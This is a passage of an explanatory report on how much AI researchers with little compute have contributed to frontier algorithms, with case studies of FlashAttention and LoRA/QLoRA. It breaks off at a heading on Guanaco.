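# What AI researchers with little compute have contributed to frontier algorithms, and what this implies for automated research

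## Algorithmic progress, compute and who counts as compute-poor

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement that comes from better methods rather than bigger computers. A change in method counts if it lets a model reach the same performance with less computation ("compute"), or better performance with the same amount. Some methods used in the strongest language models began with small groups using a handful of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI training runs, while others came from experiments that only a few companies could afford.

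How much algorithmic progress depends on large experiments has become a practical question because AI systems can now do part of an AI researcher's job, including proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. If small groups find methods that frontier developers (the companies behind the most capable models) adopt, then many automated researchers, each with little compute, might do the same. But if the important methods come mostly from very large experiments, adding researchers without adding chips would help much less. The answer also bears on how likely a software intelligence explosion is, in which progress accelerates as AI systems improve AI software while the stock of hardware stays fixed.

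### How a language model trains

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a score called the loss measures how bad the prediction was. The gradient measures how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. An optimizer is the rule that uses the gradient to update the parameters. The simplest optimizer computes W ← W − ηG, where W is a table of parameters, G is its gradient and η is a small step size. Better optimizers average past gradients or reshape the step to reach a given loss in fewer steps.

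Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Post-training covers the later phases that shape its behaviour and reasoning. Fine-tuning, which makes up much of post-training, trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It is also what most people outside the big companies can afford, since someone else has already paid for the pre-training.

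Most current language models are transformers, and the operation at the heart of a transformer is attention. Each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into tables Q, K and V, they combine as

softmax(QK^T/√d)V

The product QK^T holds one score for every pair of tokens. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, stops them from growing with d. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors. With n tokens there are n² scores, so a text twice as long needs four times as many.

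### From FLOP to weeks on a server

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a training run's compute is the total number of FLOP it uses. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

The H100, a data-centre GPU from Nvidia, can do at most about 10^15 such operations a second at 16-bit precision. Real training code spends much of its time waiting for data, so 40% of the peak is a fair assumption. At that rate, eight H100s, which fill one standard server, do about 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP a second, or roughly 10^21 in four days. This agrees well enough with measurement. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed short stretches of training and extrapolated that a full run of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters,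 would take four days on eight H100s.

In this report, "compute-poor" means working with less than about 10^22 FLOP for a whole project, including failed attempts, or about five weeks on the same server. The threshold is arbitrary, but moving it by a factor of three in either direction would change little, because estimates from the research institute Epoch AI show that the frontier is far above it. The last column is calculated by division.

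| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Time on eight H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-poor line | 10^22 | 5 weeks |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210 years |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380 years |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1,500 years |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4,600 years |

Epoch AI rates its training compute estimates for Llama and Grok-3 as high-precision but its estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative, because developers publish little. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50,000 times the compute-poor line. The training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020.

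The final training run accounts for only part of the compute a developer uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that it split its compute that year about evenly between research and serving users. Half of those chips, at 40% utilisation, would perform 10^22 FLOP in about thirty seconds. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas's explanation that a developer wants to know the algorithm is right before it bets on a large run.

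The compute used to first show that an idea works (discovery compute) should be counted separately from the compute used later to check that it still works in much larger models (validation compute). A student can run the discovery experiments and leave validation to a company.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain puts the benefits of many different methods on one scale. It is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to match the new method's performance. Suppose two models each train with 10^21 FLOP, and the old method reaches a loss of 2.60 while the new one reaches 2.50. If the old method needs 3 × 10^21 FLOP to reach 2.50, the gain is 3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the example of an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss, which has a gain of 2. The paper estimates a gain of 7.2 for the whole transformer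 architecture over earlier designs, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7, a width typical of estimates in the field.

A single number also hides a dependence on scale. Let the old method's loss (above whatever floor no model can get under) fall with compute C as a·C^(−α), and the new method's as b·C^(−β). Setting the old method's loss at k·C equal to the new method's loss at C gives the gain k:

k = (a/b)^(1/α) · C^((β−α)/α)

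If the two exponents are equal, C cancels out and the gain is scale-invariant, meaning it is the same at every size of run. If the new method's exponent is larger, the gain grows with compute, so a figure for it is meaningful only with the size of run at which it was measured.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that transformers displaced, and found that the efficiency gain grew with scale. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the gain was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16; naively extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives more than 20,000-fold. The paper concludes that two scale-dependent changes could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a better division of compute between model size and training data. The extrapolation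 is questionable because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion concerns runs 100,000 times larger.

Even the weaker version of the point is still a problem for anyone with only four GPUs. A method's gain in a small experiment can grow or shrink with scale, so somebody has to run the larger test.

Estimates of the overall pace are even less certain. The best guess in the Epoch AI essay is about tenfold a year for all improvements in training software, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The essay attributes a large part of that to better training data rather than new algorithms.

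### What a university group can use

Three studies put typical research compute at about four GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four at a time, for days. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 accepted papers from 2022 to 2024 and found a median of four. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted hardware details from papers at three leading language-processing conferences. The median configuration rose from about 91 TFLOP/s (trillion operations a second) in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, the peak speed of four A100s, the H100's predecessor. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

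Those medians give some support to the threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Hao and colleagues put the average project at 161 days. Four A100s running continuously for that long at 40% utilisation would do about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, so the threshold is just above the most a typical academic project could get from its hardware. Few projects can come close to that maximum, because the machines are shared. In the 2024 survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, 41% could not run one job across several servers, and one respondent reported waiting two to three days for a GPU.

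Newer chips have reached campuses in small numbers. Syracuse University's *Research Computing Updates* announces 16 H100s for the university's shared pool and a three-day limit on each job. Eight H100s do about 8 × 10^20 FLOP in three days. Columbia University (2026) lists 158 GPUs on its Insomnia cluster, six of them H100s.

National machines can give academics much more compute. Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened to academics in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, have together served 414 projects from 43 British universities, according to a government-commissioned evaluation cited in Salmon (2026), *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. One academic team has used 180,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University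 of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. At 40% utilisation, that would be about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 26 times the compute-poor line.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the American counterpart, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. But access to the national systems has been uneven, with the most research-intensive universities supplying about 71% of users from 2014 to 2023.

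None of this means that universities build frontier models. Companies produced more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, according to a Stanford University count cited in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026).

### Is compute what holds researchers back?

The most direct evidence on this predates ChatGPT. In the spring and summer of 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI researchers in the United States and got 410 complete responses. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90% called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget had doubled, about half would have spent first on people and about a fifth on compute. Academics had paid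 less for computing than industry researchers, but the two groups reported similar GPU-hours.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The sample included researchers in robotics, computer vision and many other areas that don't need large models. An hour on a cheap GPU counted the same as an hour on an expensive one, a limitation that Gelles and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers also adapt to the compute they have. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who has given up on pre-training experiments will not report that a lack of compute stopped one. The academics who already used the most compute were the most worried of any group about getting enough of it, and they probably most resemble the people who would invent a new training method.

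In a later survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents rated their computing clusters three out of five or lower, though the survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media. Later studies by Hao and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues found that papers from institutions with more compute tend to collect more citations, but Chen and colleagues showed that the tendency is weak. Between 2020 and 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers accounted for 84 to 90% of the reported hardware capability but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile. Citations are a poor measure of adoption by a frontier developer, but the result suggests that four GPUs are enough for work that other researchers find useful.

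How much automated researchers would help depends largely on whether skilled people or compute is the scarce input. Cheap automated researchers would relieve a shortage of skilled people, but if compute is scarce, they would compete with human researchers for it.

### Origin, cost and usefulness

A method can come from a university, take little compute to discover, or be useful at the frontier without having the other two properties, but discussions of small-group research tend to conflate the three.

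Whether researchers work at a university or a company is a poor guide to how much compute they can use. The Bristol team is academic but, judging by its GPU-hours, far from compute-poor. Internships and joint projects also give some academics access to company clusters with hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report. Company researchers can lack compute too. Andrew Dai, then at Google, concluded that he could not get enough there for an idea about image understanding and left to pursue it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). A method discovered with little compute, at a university or a company, may still fail at scale, or it may work but go unused because an existing method already serves the same purpose.

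Five questions keep these properties apart in any given case:

- Who did the work, and where did they get their hardware?
- How much discovery compute did it take?
- Who validated it in larger models, and how large were they?
- Which frontier developers have adopted it, and how does anyone know?
- How big is the gain, and of what kind?

It is usually hard to tell how much compute a project used. Papers rarely state a total in FLOP, and the figures they do give tend to be too low. Where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its first author's account, 46% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper disclosed, often on unpublished experiments. Adoption is also hard to trace because several leading developers no longer describe their methods, so the best evidence comes from those that still do.

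Compute-equivalent gain captures only some of the benefits of a new algorithm. A method that fits a large model into the memory of one GPU may save no arithmetic but still determine who can do the work. Famous successes are a biased sample of what small groups try, so individual cases should be considered alongside a broader count, such as a catalogue of 36 innovations.

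## FlashAttention: the same calculation with less memory traffic

FlashAttention is a method for computing attention on a GPU. It produces the same output as standard attention but moves far less data in and out of the GPU's main memory. Dao, Fu and colleagues introduced it in *FlashAttention* (2022). Four of the five authors were at Stanford University and one was at the University at Buffalo. Meta used the method in Llama 3, according to the catalogue of 36 innovations in Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

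### Why standard attention is slow

Most of a GPU's memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits outside the processor chip. An A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes of HBM and can move 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second to or from it. The on-chip memory is about ten times as fast but much smaller, with 192 kilobytes for each of the processor's 108 cores.

Standard attention reads from and writes to HBM at every step. The GPU computes the table of scores, S = QK^T/√d, and writes it to HBM. It then reads S back, applies softmax and writes out the table of weights, P. Finally, it reads P back and multiplies it by V.

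For a text of N = 8,192 tokens, S and P each have N² entries, or about 67 million. At two bytes per entry (16-bit numbers), each table takes up 134 megabytes, while Q, K and V take up only about one megabyte each when d = 64. Each layer of a transformer runs many copies of attention, called heads, in parallel, and every head has its own S and P.

Writing and reading both tables moves 537 megabytes per head, which takes about 0.36 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes a second. The two matrix multiplications need 4N²d operations, or about 17 billion. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion a second, so the arithmetic could finish in about 0.055 milliseconds. The GPU therefore spends most of its time waiting for memory.

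### Computing softmax in pieces

FlashAttention keeps S and P out of HBM by computing a small tile of scores in on-chip memory, using it and then discarding it. Softmax makes this difficult because it divides every weight by a sum over the whole row, and a tile holds only part of the row.

For a row of scores s, softmax gives token j the weight exp(s_j − m)/ℓ, where m is the largest score in the row and ℓ is the sum of exp(s_j − m) over the row. Subtracting m doesn't change the result, but it stops the exponentials from overflowing. FlashAttention keeps a running value of m and ℓ for each row and corrects them as new scores come in. In the loop order of the second version, the GPU does the following for each block of queries:

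1. Load the queries into on-chip memory, and start each row with m = −∞, ℓ = 0 and an output o of zero.
2. Load the next block of keys and values, and compute the scores for that tile.
3. Set m_new to the larger of m and the tile's largest score.
4. Multiply ℓ and o by exp(m − m_new), so that the old totals are relative to the new maximum.
5. Add the tile's exponentials to ℓ, and the values weighted by those exponentials to o.
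6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no keys remain, then divide o by ℓ and write the result to HBM.

For example, a row could have the scores 1, 2, 4 and 3, split into two tiles of two, with the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40 as the corresponding values.

| Stage | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first tile (1, 2) | 2 | 1.368 | 23.68 |
| Old totals multiplied by exp(2 − 4) | 4 | 0.185 | 3.20 |
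| After adding the second tile (4, 3) | 4 | 1.553 | 47.92 |

Dividing 47.92 by 1.553 gives 30.86, which is also what softmax gives on all four scores at once.

Training also needs a backward pass, which uses P to compute gradients, so standard implementations keep P in memory. FlashAttention discards it and stores only the output and the softmax totals for each row. The second version combines these totals into a single number per row, L = m + log ℓ. During the backward pass, the GPU reloads the queries and keys, recomputes each tile of scores S, and recovers that tile of P as exp(S − L). For 8,192 tokens, each head stores 8,192 extra numbers instead of 67 million.

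### How much traffic this saves

Standard attention moves on the order of Nd + N² numbers to and from HBM. FlashAttention moves on the order of N²d²/M, where M is how many numbers fit in on-chip memory, for any M between d and Nd. On-chip memory holds about M/d rows, so the queries form about Nd/M blocks. For each block, the GPU reads all the keys and values, about Nd numbers, for a total of about N²d²/M.

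For long texts, FlashAttention therefore reduces memory traffic by a factor of roughly M/d². With 100 kilobytes of on-chip memory, which holds 50,000 16-bit numbers, the factor is about 12 for d = 64 and about 3 for d = 128. These estimates are rough because the bounds ignore constant factors, but Dao and colleagues measured up to nine times less traffic, and smaller speedups at d = 128. They also proved that no exact method can beat FlashAttention's bound for every size of on-chip memory, because when M is as large as Nd, the bound is about the size of the inputs, which any method must read.

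The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that memory traffic and arithmetic both still grow with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention only makes the constant factor much smaller.

The clearest measurement in the 2022 paper is of attention in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 OpenAI model. It covers a forward and a backward pass on texts of 1,024 tokens, run on one A100.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
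|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| HBM traffic (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

Recomputation adds 13% to the arithmetic, yet the calculation runs nearly six times as fast.

### What earlier work supplied

Little of the mathematics was new, and Dao and colleagues call tiling and recomputation well-established techniques. The running maximum and sum come from *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (Milakov and Gimelshein, 2018), which used them to compute softmax with one fewer pass over the data. This cut memory accesses by a factor of 1.33 and made softmax about 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast on a V100, an older Nvidia GPU.

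*Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory* (Rabe and Staats, 2021), a paper from Google, applied the idea to attention. For a text of 16,384 tokens, its method needed 59 times less memory when running a model and 32 times less when computing gradients. But it ran at about the same speed as standard attention, because it was designed to reduce the amount of memory in use at once, not the number of reads and writes. It also keeps a temporary output for every block and combines them at the end, whereas FlashAttention updates one output as it goes. Barnett estimates that the paper's experiments used 1.95 × 10^18 FLOP, which eight H100s at 40% utilisation would perform in about ten minutes.

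Dao and colleagues also built on existing code, an open-source Nvidia program that ran all of attention as a single kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) but handled only texts of up to 512 tokens. At those lengths, FlashAttention was between 4% slower and 8% faster than Nvidia's program. Its main advantage was on longer texts. The university group's contribution was to recognise that memory traffic determined the speed and to write the difficult low-level code that reduced that traffic.

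### The 2022 experiments

The model-training tests ran on one server with eight A100s. With FlashAttention, training BERT-large, a 2018 language model, to a target accuracy took 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 20.0 minutes for the Nvidia code that held the record in MLPerf, an industry speed competition. For GPT-2, the group compared FlashAttention with the widely used Hugging Face code and with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's optimised training code.

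| Training time in days | Hugging Face | Megatron-LM | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9.5 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.0 | 11.5 | 6.9 |

Megatron-LM is the fairer baseline, and against it the speedup was about 1.7. The finished models were equally good at predicting text.

FlashAttention also made it practical to train on longer texts. GPT-2 small with FlashAttention and a context of 4,096 tokens trained in 3.6 days, still faster than Megatron-LM with a context of 1,024. The longer context lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to 17.5. On Path-X, a test in which a model reads an image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels, earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than chance. A transformer with FlashAttention scored 61.4%.

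Barnett estimates that the paper's experiments used 6.22 × 10^20 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the compute-poor line, on hardware with a peak of about 2,540 TFLOP/s, close to that of eight A100s (2,496). The FLOP figure may be too low. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training GPT-2 small and medium once each takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and the paper reports three runs of each. Those six runs took 56 days in total, and eight A100s at 40% utilisation would do about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. Even by this higher estimate, the published GPT-2 runs used only about half the compute-poor line. Failed experiments would add to that, but nobody outside the group knows by how much.

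### Why exactness makes validation cheap

FlashAttention mostly doesn't need to be tested in larger models, because it doesn't change what a model learns. Dao and colleagues proved by induction over the blocks that the output after the last block equals softmax(QK^T)V, and the proof applies to a model of any size. With exact arithmetic, a frontier model trained with FlashAttention would have the same loss at every step as one trained without it.

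That leaves speed and numerical accuracy to test. Speed tests take very little compute. Repeating the GPT-2 medium measurement a hundred times takes about 7.5 × 10^12 FLOP, roughly an eighty-millionth of Barnett's estimate for the whole paper. Nearly all the compute in that estimate went into training complete models to demonstrate the benefit.

FlashAttention's accuracy needs testing because it adds numbers in a different order from standard attention, and computer rounding makes the results slightly different. In the GPT-2 runs, prediction error during training followed almost the same curve as with the standard code. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) later compared several implementations with a 64-bit reference calculation. In 16-bit arithmetic, the typical error was 1.9 × 10^−4 for FlashAttention and 3.2 × 10^−4 for standard attention. FlashAttention was more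 accurate because it keeps intermediate results in 32-bit numbers.

Barnett makes the same argument about exact reimplementations in general. He writes that they need no large training runs, though some, such as methods that spread training over thousands of GPUs, need a lot of hardware for short tests. FlashAttention runs on one GPU, so testing it didn't require that much hardware.

But the argument depends on the new method being exact. The third version of FlashAttention has an optional 8-bit mode with an error of 9.1 × 10^−3, which is 2.6 times smaller than that of a simple 8-bit implementation but nearly fifty times larger than that of the 16-bit mode. Rounding errors of that size might affect training, and Shah and colleagues left their effect on large training runs for later work. The worry is reasonable, since *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) uses FlashAttention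 as its case study of training runs that break down in low precision. A group with four GPUs can thoroughly verify the exact version but can't determine whether the 8-bit version is safe for a frontier run.

### Versions 2, 3 and 4

Dao and colleagues warned in 2022 that each variant of attention needed its own low-level code, and that the code might not carry over to other kinds of GPU. Later versions of FlashAttention were largely responding to new hardware.

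Tri Dao, the lead author, wrote the second version alone while affiliated with Princeton and Stanford. The original reached only 25 to 40% of an A100's peak speed (Dao, 2023, *FlashAttention-2*). An A100 does matrix multiplication 16 times as fast as other arithmetic, so Dao removed as much of the other arithmetic as he could, for instance by dividing by ℓ once at the end instead of after every block. He also split long texts among the GPU's cores so that fewer sat idle. He credits that idea, and the order of the loops, to Phil Tillet, who had already used both in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. The new version was about twice as fast as the first. Two Stanford groups supplied compute, and the training tests again used eight A100s.

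On the H100, however, this code reached only 35% of peak. Version 3 had six authors, from Colfax Research, Meta, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Princeton and Together AI. An H100 can do 989 trillion matrix-multiplication operations a second but only 3.9 trillion exponentials, so with d = 128, the exponentials in softmax take half as long as the matrix multiplications. Shah and colleagues overlapped the two by having one group of threads compute exponentials while another multiplies matrices, and then swapping them. The forward pass became 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2's and reached 75% of peak.

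The speed tests for FlashAttention-3 used one H100. Meta, Together AI and Princeton provided compute, and Nvidia engineers helped the researchers understand how to program the chip. A small university group could have paid for the computation, but getting the newest chip and advice from Nvidia would have been harder.

FlashAttention-4 (2026) targets Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, where the imbalance is worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that Blackwell doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, while the units for exponentials improved more slowly. Version 4 therefore approximates exponentials with polynomials in software. The running maximum and sum are still central to the method, according to *AVO* (2026). Even a consumer card from the same generation is a poor substitute for the data-centre chip when developing such code. *MpFA* (2026) notes that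 consumer and data-centre Blackwell chips feed data to their arithmetic units differently, so code for a consumer RTX 5090 cannot fully exploit the data-centre chip.

Much of the recent work comes from companies. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) made attention 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4 on one B200, a data-centre Blackwell chip. Two of its three authors work at Meta, and the third, a lead author of FlashAttention-3, works at Colfax. In the tests in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026), Nvidia's closed-source library, cuDNN, was the fastest existing implementation in 54 of 182 cases on the H100's generation of chips and in 92 of 124 on Blackwell. The original insight came from a university, but FlashAttention has not kept its lead over Nvidia's own code on the newest hardware.

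FlashAttention's adoption is well documented for a method of this kind. In 2023, Dao reported that it was widely used to train large transformers and to run them for users. PyTorch, the standard software library for AI research, includes FlashAttention, so many people use it without choosing it. The best evidence of adoption by a frontier developer comes from Meta, which used it in Llama 3, contributed an author to version 3 and is still improving the code.

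### A gain that FLOP counts miss

FlashAttention saves time and memory without reducing the number of operations. Measured in FLOP, its compute-equivalent gain is at most 1, and slightly less if the count includes recomputation. Any estimate of algorithmic progress based on the FLOP needed to reach a given loss will therefore show no gain from it, even though a developer that pays for GPUs by the hour benefits greatly.

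The speedup is larger for longer text. Dao trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on eight A100s, with and without FlashAttention-2. With 2,048 tokens of context, FlashAttention-2 raised training speed from 142 to 196 TFLOP/s per GPU, a factor of 1.4. With 8,192 tokens, training speed rose from 72 to 220 TFLOP/s per GPU, a factor of 3.1.

The overall speedup also depends on the model's size, because only attention gets faster. Using Dao's formula for counting operations and the usual approximation for a transformer's parameter count, attention takes about N/(6h) times as many operations as the rest of the model, where N is the text length in tokens and h is the model's width (the length of the vector that represents each token). At 8,192 tokens, that ratio is 0.67 for a width of 2,048 but only 0.08 for a width of 16,384, so at a fixed text length the overall speedup shrinks as models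 get wider. FlashAttention's exactness guarantees that it won't change a frontier model's output, but it may not save as much time there as in a smaller model.

Longer contexts have the opposite effect, and FlashAttention helped make them practical. It also weakened the case for approximate attention, which saves operations but can lose accuracy. On a set of long-text tasks in the 2022 paper, an approximation called Linformer made training 2.5 times as fast but averaged 54.9% accuracy. FlashAttention made it 2.4 times as fast and averaged 59.8%. Linformer overtook FlashAttention in raw speed on texts longer than about 1,000 tokens. FlashAttention's computation still grows with the square of the text's length, which is why some developers still pursue layers whose computation grows only in proportion to length.

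## LoRA and QLoRA: cheap fine-tuning, and who invented it

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. QLoRA also compresses the original parameters, which lets a much larger model fit on one GPU. Both save memory, as FlashAttention does, but unlike FlashAttention they don't exactly reproduce the results of the method they replace. A model tuned with LoRA can perform worse than one tuned by updating all its parameters, so researchers have to compare the two.

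LoRA came from Microsoft, though many academics use it. All eight researchers who introduced it in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) worked there, though one also listed an address at Carnegie Mellon University. Their largest test used GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, which no university group could then have trained or even held in memory. Four researchers at the University of Washington introduced QLoRA in *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023).

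### Why full fine-tuning needs so much memory

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. For each one, the GPU must store its value, its gradient and the running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. According to Dettmers and colleagues, fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-65B this way takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory, or 12 bytes per parameter. Only two of those bytes hold the parameter's 16-bit value. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) notes that even a model with 7 billion parameters can need more than 100 gigabytes.

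Each fine-tuned version is also a complete copy of the model. A hundred versions of GPT-3 would fill 35 terabytes, which was a problem for a company that wanted to adapt one model to many tasks.

### Learning a low-rank update

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, into W + ΔW. Full fine-tuning learns every entry of ΔW separately. LoRA instead requires ΔW to be a product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is small. BA is then the sum of r matrices, each the product of one column of B and one row of A. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that a small r would be enough because earlier studies had found that pretrained models can learn a task even when training can move them in only a few directions.

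For an input x, the layer then computes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

where α is a constant that sets the size of the update. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze W, fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so training starts from the original model.
2. Run a batch of examples, and pass the gradient back through W to A and B.
3. Update only A and B, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends.
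4. Add (α/r)BA to W. The merged matrix is the same size as the original, so the tuned model runs at the same speed.

The last step gave LoRA an advantage over earlier "adapter" methods, which inserted extra layers into the model. In a test where GPT-2 medium processed one short text at a time, those layers slowed it by 21 to 30%.

GPT-3's vectors have 12,288 entries, so a square weight matrix has 12,288², or about 151 million, parameters. With r = 8, B and A together have 2 × 12,288 × 8, or about 197,000, which is 768 times fewer. Hu and colleagues reduced the total further by adapting only the query and value matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers. At r = 4, that left 18.9 million trainable parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth of the model. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the frozen weights took up nearly all of the 350.

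LoRA reduces the arithmetic by much less. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, counts the multiply-adds for an N × N weight matrix W. In full fine-tuning, the forward pass takes N², and the backward pass takes N² to carry the gradient to earlier layers and another N² to compute the gradient of W. LoRA replaces that last N² with about 6Nr, so when r is small it needs slightly more than two-thirds as many operations as full fine-tuning.

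### The test on GPT-3

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on GPT-3 with three tasks: writing database queries (WikiSQL), judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) and summarising conversations (SAMSum).

| Method | Trained parameters | WikiSQL accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | SAMSum ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 175 billion | 73.8% | 89.5% | 52.0 |
| LoRA | 4.7 million | 73.4% | 91.7% | 53.8 |
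| LoRA | 37.7 million | 74.0% | 91.6% | 53.4 |

Scores typically varied by about 0.5 points between runs on WikiSQL, 0.1 on MultiNLI and 0.2 on SAMSum. LoRA therefore matched full fine-tuning on the first task and beat it on the other two. Its lead may partly reflect a weak baseline, since training only GPT-3's bias terms also beat full fine-tuning on MultiNLI, with 91.0%. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes a 2022 critique of studies claiming that methods that use less compute equal full fine-tuning. According to the critique, these studies often chose the best version of a model and reported its score on the same data, and they rarely tested for statistical significance.

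LoRA's rank hardly affected its score on WikiSQL, which was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Hu and colleagues warned that a small rank would not suit every task, such as learning a language absent from pre-training.

A university group could have discovered LoRA, because it also worked on smaller models, including RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, and two sizes of GPT-2. Even the GPT-3 runs probably took little compute. At four FLOP per parameter per token, 10^22 FLOP would cover 14 billion tokens, far more than fine-tuning datasets of this kind contain. The barriers to using GPT-3 were memory and access, since the frozen weights alone would fill eleven 32-gigabyte V100s and OpenAI had not released them.

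### How QLoRA compresses the frozen model

LoRA still has to keep the whole original model in memory, which takes 130 gigabytes for LLaMA-65B at 16 bits per weight. QLoRA cuts this to about a quarter by storing each weight in 4 bits. Compressing weights to run a model was already common, and Dettmers had worked on LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that is in Barnett's catalogue. But the existing methods failed when used for training. QLoRA avoids this by training only the adapters (the B and A matrices), which stay in 16 bits. Each time a layer runs, the GPU expands that layer's 4-bit weights to 16 bits for the multiplication, so QLoRA saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

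The compression splits the weights into blocks of 64. It divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, rounds the result to the nearest of 16 levels, and stores a 4-bit code for that level. For example, if the largest absolute value in a block is 0.08, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.25. The nearest level is about 0.246, so the GPU later recovers the weight as about 0.0197.

Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so QLoRA's number format, 4-bit NormalFloat, places its levels closer together near zero, where many of the weights are. Each level then covers about the same share of a normal distribution, whereas evenly spaced levels would waste codes on the extremes. Average perplexity across several models was 27.4 with NormalFloat, 34.3 with 4-bit integers, and 29.5 with the better of two ordinary 4-bit floating-point formats.

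Undoing the division also requires storing each block's largest value. At 32 bits per block of 64 weights, these constants add 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantization compresses the constants to 8 bits each, in groups of 256, and stores one 32-bit number per group. This reduces the overhead to 8/64 + 32/(64 × 256), or 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about three gigabytes on a 65-billion-parameter model.

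Paged optimizers handle brief spikes in memory use by moving optimizer data to the computer's ordinary memory when the GPU runs out of space, then bringing it back for the next update. Dettmers and colleagues saw no slowdown on 65B models with a batch size of 16, but they did not measure how much training would slow with heavier paging.

### Guanaco, and how good it really was

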